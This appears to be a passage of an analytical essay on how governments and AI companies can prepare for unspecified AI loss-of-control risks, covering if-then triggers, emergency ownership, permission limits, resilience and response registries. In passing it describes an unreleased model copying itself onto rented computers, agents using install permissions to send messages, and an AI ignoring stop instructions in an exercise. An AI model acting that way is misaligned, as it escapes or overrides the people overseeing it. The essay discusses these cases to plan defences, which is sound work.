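In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary at once. If each independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be about 28% (0.9^12). A government with half of them might be little better off than one with none. However, the count of 12 may be too high, because a rater who considers each capability in turn may say too often that the response would fail without it. More raters would help to show whether this happened.

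A full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 combinations, which require 9,100 ratings from each rater. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that AI models could do some of the rating once somebody has checked them against experts. They also acknowledge that weighting every scenario equally is itself a choice, since adding three more cyber scenarios would favour the capabilities those scenarios need. The method ranks capabilities by priority but doesn't determine how much to spend on each.

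The main limitation for unspecified risks is that every scenario comes from published sources and belongs to one of four known classes. The method works for a danger outside those classes only if that danger requires the same responses. Researchers could test this by ranking the capabilities with one class left out, then checking whether the ranking suits the missing class. In the pilot, scenarios within a class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, which offers some hope that the class doesn't matter much.

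### Triggers

The method helps identify which measures to prepare but not when to use them. AI companies have mostly addressed the timing with if-then commitments, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. These commitments are useful because people who disagree about whether or when a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

If-then commitments are weak against unspecified risks because the "if" must be something testers can measure, and nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. Even when a danger is known, disagreement about where the threshold lies causes problems. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players can avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money between them. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation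 collapses because each player doubts that the others will pay.

One improvement is to act when tests fail to rule out a danger, without waiting for them to prove it, so that weak testing leads to more caution instead of less. Suppose a company would add safeguards if its model enabled at least one novice in five to complete a dangerous procedure. Ten novices try a harmless version, and all fail. A trigger that requires signs of danger would not apply. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so a company that has to rule out the danger would add the safeguards. If 30 novices tried and all failed, the upper limit would fall below 10%, and the company could leave the safeguards off.

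Anthropic applied extra biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July, because they could not rule out the danger. This approach worked because the companies knew which danger they were trying to rule out. Nobody can rule out a danger that nobody has described, so a trigger covering every possible danger would always be on, which would amount to a ban.

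Companies can also base a trigger on how fast they expect AI to improve. Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met a threshold in its safety policy because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. It must also be plausible that AI's own contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

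This trigger suits an unspecified risk better than most because it depends on the speed of AI progress, not on a particular route to harm. Using expectations also helps because the evidence is delayed. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has accelerated, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later added that this had happened before.

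But outsiders can't check a company's expectations, so a company that wanted to avoid a trigger of this kind could lower its forecasts. METR had access to Anthropic's private figures and calculated that they implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic redacted forecasts about future models from METR's public assessment, so readers can't judge the November decision.

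The measures in the "then" part are also fairly mild. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work, use AI to watch for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more research on security and alignment. These are sensible steps against an unknown danger, but none of them requires the company to slow down. Anthropic has a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

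### What each broad measure assumes

No measure is completely independent of the mechanism. Even a very general one works only if the danger has certain features.

| Measure | What it assumes about the danger | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers and clear ownership | Someone notices it in time, and an order can still stop it | Harm builds up for years before anyone calls it an emergency |
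| Outside access to companies | Signs of it appear inside a company | It arises only when many companies' systems interact |
| General resilience | Enough of society survives to recover | The first failure is permanent |
| Limits on the pace of development | It comes from more capable AI, and people can use the extra time | It comes from models already in use, or from a country that ignores the limit |

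To show why ownership matters, Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody has to detect this, and one agency has to take charge, with the legal power to make a cloud company switch the computers off. A government can settle all of this without knowing why the model did it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each of four classes of crisis. A crisis outside those classes would still have no owner, so governments should also name a default, such as the Cabinet Office in Britain, to take charge until somebody works out which institution should handle it.

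Giving a minister emergency power to shut down any AI system in the country adds to one of the four threat classes, the concentration of power. Time limits and a requirement for quick parliamentary approval would reduce that risk, whatever caused the emergency.

Outside access is cheap, and companies have started to accept it. But it would have helped little in the payments case, because each developer's records showed only a few extra transfers.

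Governments and companies can also limit what AI systems can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, recommend this because researchers don't yet understand how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. An organisation can still decide where it uses a system, what resources the system can use, and what it has permission to do. A model that summarises patients' notes needs to read them, but it doesn't need to send emails or change prescriptions. With fewer permissions, it can do less damage, whether the cause is a hostile goal or an ordinary bug.

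Stix and colleagues advise organisations to consider every action a resource could make possible. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that is, since the agents used their permission to install software to send messages. Restricting permissions therefore reduces the number of unforeseen routes to harm, but some will remain.

Limiting the pace of AI development gives people more time to put the other measures in place. Suppose a government needs two years to build a way of containing AI systems across its economy. If progress doubles in speed, by the time the government finishes it will face systems that would otherwise have arrived after four years, and its plans may be out of date. Companies are reluctant to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but agrees to pace its work only if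 the whole industry does.

### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case for putting resilience first. They expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did, because hospitals, banks and governments take years to adopt a technology even after it works. On that view, problems will appear while they are still small enough to fix.

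They also think that restricting access to powerful AI would make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build it, a flaw in one company's model affects everyone who depends on that model, and defenders have less experience with the technology when an attacker eventually gets hold of it. They would put many defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan the message and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. These defences also work against human fraudsters, and they are attractive for unspecified risks because a bank can reverse a payment without knowing why somebody sent it.

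The standard reply is that resilience works only if society can recover from the first failure. Collman, Rogero and Brewer contrast cars with advanced AI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, though they aren't answering Narayanan and Kapoor. People mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. The delay killed a great many people, but society could survive it because no car crash can end civilisation. Collman and colleagues think that the harm from advanced AI has no such limit.

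Sienicki and Sienicki's formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Without its final term, it gives the chance of an existential outcome as *p*(1 − *Q*), where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding an existential outcome if a catastrophe happens. Restriction mainly lowers *p*, and resilience mainly raises *Q*. If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, the result is 1%. Either halving *p* to 5% or raising *Q* to 95% would cut that to 0.5%, so the government should buy whichever is cheaper. But if the catastrophe leaves no survivors, or leaves AI systems permanently in charge, *Q* is zero however many backup generators the country has, and only lowering *p* would help.

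Stix and colleagues separate these cases in their scale of loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, though this may take enormous effort and resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Resilience is useful only against the bounded kind.

The reply will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor as long as they doubt that a sudden, permanent loss is realistic. A government that is unsure can still do a lot that both sides should accept, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise among officials. The two sides conflict over measures such as encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor see these measures as a source of resilience, but acknowledge that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can recall every copy of a model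 that the public has downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw one that it runs on its own computers. It therefore makes sense to delay releasing models that might pose an unrecoverable danger for download until testers know more.

### Two criticisms of present policies

Collman and colleagues wrote their essay for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, but the views are their own and not necessarily the institute's. They reviewed safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025, and accused the companies of being unreasonably confident.

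Collman and colleagues compare developing AI to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting them, and takes precautions against those they can't detect. The researchers found that most companies tried to avoid the dangers they could detect, some did a little to improve detection, and almost none took precautions against undetected dangers. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough, but poor understanding of a danger is a reason for a wider safety margin, not for leaving it out. Anthropic did also undertake to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk.

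They propose that companies publish an estimate of the total risk, including from unknown causes, and the amount they are willing to accept. They think a guess is better than nothing, because others can criticise it and the company can update it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers applies fully here, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate them. A false figure of 0.1% might also reassure people more than no figure would. Companies could answer most of the criticism without estimating a total, by publishing how often their tests miss deliberately planted dangers and by leaving safety margins that don't depend on a list of known risks. Nuclear engineers create such margins with redundant systems, which is why, as Collman and colleagues point out, a plant can often survive several failures that nobody had seen before.

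Several of the policies have changed since the review. Anthropic now reports regularly on overall risk, which is closer to what the critics wanted. OpenAI has dropped its search for "unknown-unknowns". The critics had praised the aim of that search but found its methods inadequate.

Mengesha's coordination-gap paper, from March 2026, argues that companies' policies cover disaster prevention in some detail, but include little about how the companies would work with governments, cloud providers and hospitals if prevention failed. Even very good prevention is likely to fail sometimes. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and faces 100 independent challenges, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

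Mengesha blames incentives for poor preparation. A company bears the whole cost of its emergency preparations, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. Vague plans also leave managers free to decide later. As a result, people in different organisations may hold their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

The proposed solution is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what it would do, what would trigger that response, and what resources it would use. Officials would then compare the plans for conflicts. A cloud company might plan to cut off every customer running a suspect model, while a hospital planned to move its records to that company's backup service. Each plan makes sense alone, but together they would leave the hospital without records.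 Organisations that failed to act when their trigger was met could lose a financial bond.

A registry would be most useful for unspecified risks if some of its scenarios described only the consequences, such as the sudden loss of a widely used model. Companies would have good reason to answer vaguely, because a precise plan could make them forfeit the bond or be used against them in court. The authority would need to reward detail, and Mengesha suggests linking good plans to lighter regulation or access to public computing. Mengesha is also the capability study's lead author, so the two papers' agreement that governments neglect response is not independent confirmation.

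### When to revise the plan

A plan for a rare event can fail years before the event without anyone noticing. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it, received no such plan, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. So the simplest check is to ask for the plan and the name of the person responsible for it. Other warning signs for an AI plan would include:

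- an exercise that recommends the same repair as the previous one
- a real incident that required a capability nobody had listed
- a drill that takes longer than the crisis would allow, such as 30 hours to cut off a model when the plan assumes four
- a company that raises a danger threshold shortly before its next model would reach it

Mengesha warns that without steady funding and specialist staff, live monitoring for these signs decays into periodic check-ins that provide no early warning. Badly chosen indicators also do damage, because false alarms lead to pressure for looser standards and missed alarms let harm build up.

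After Covid-19, Hallett recommended testing the national pandemic strategy at least every three years. That is too slow for AI, because companies release new models every few months, and at twice the old pace, three years would bring six years' worth of progress. A yearly review would be a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever something important changes, such as when an incident fits none of the planners' scenarios or a reorganisation moves responsibility to another department. Anthropic's announcement of 10 November would also justify a review, because a government that planned for the old rate of progress now has less time than it thought.

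Exercises can test how far a plan still depends on a particular mechanism. The organisers could tell officials that hospitals in three regions have lost access to their patient records and that an AI system is ignoring instructions to stop, but refuse to explain why. Observers would write down every decision the officials put off because they did not know the cause. Before the next exercise, planners would work out how to make each of those decisions without that information.
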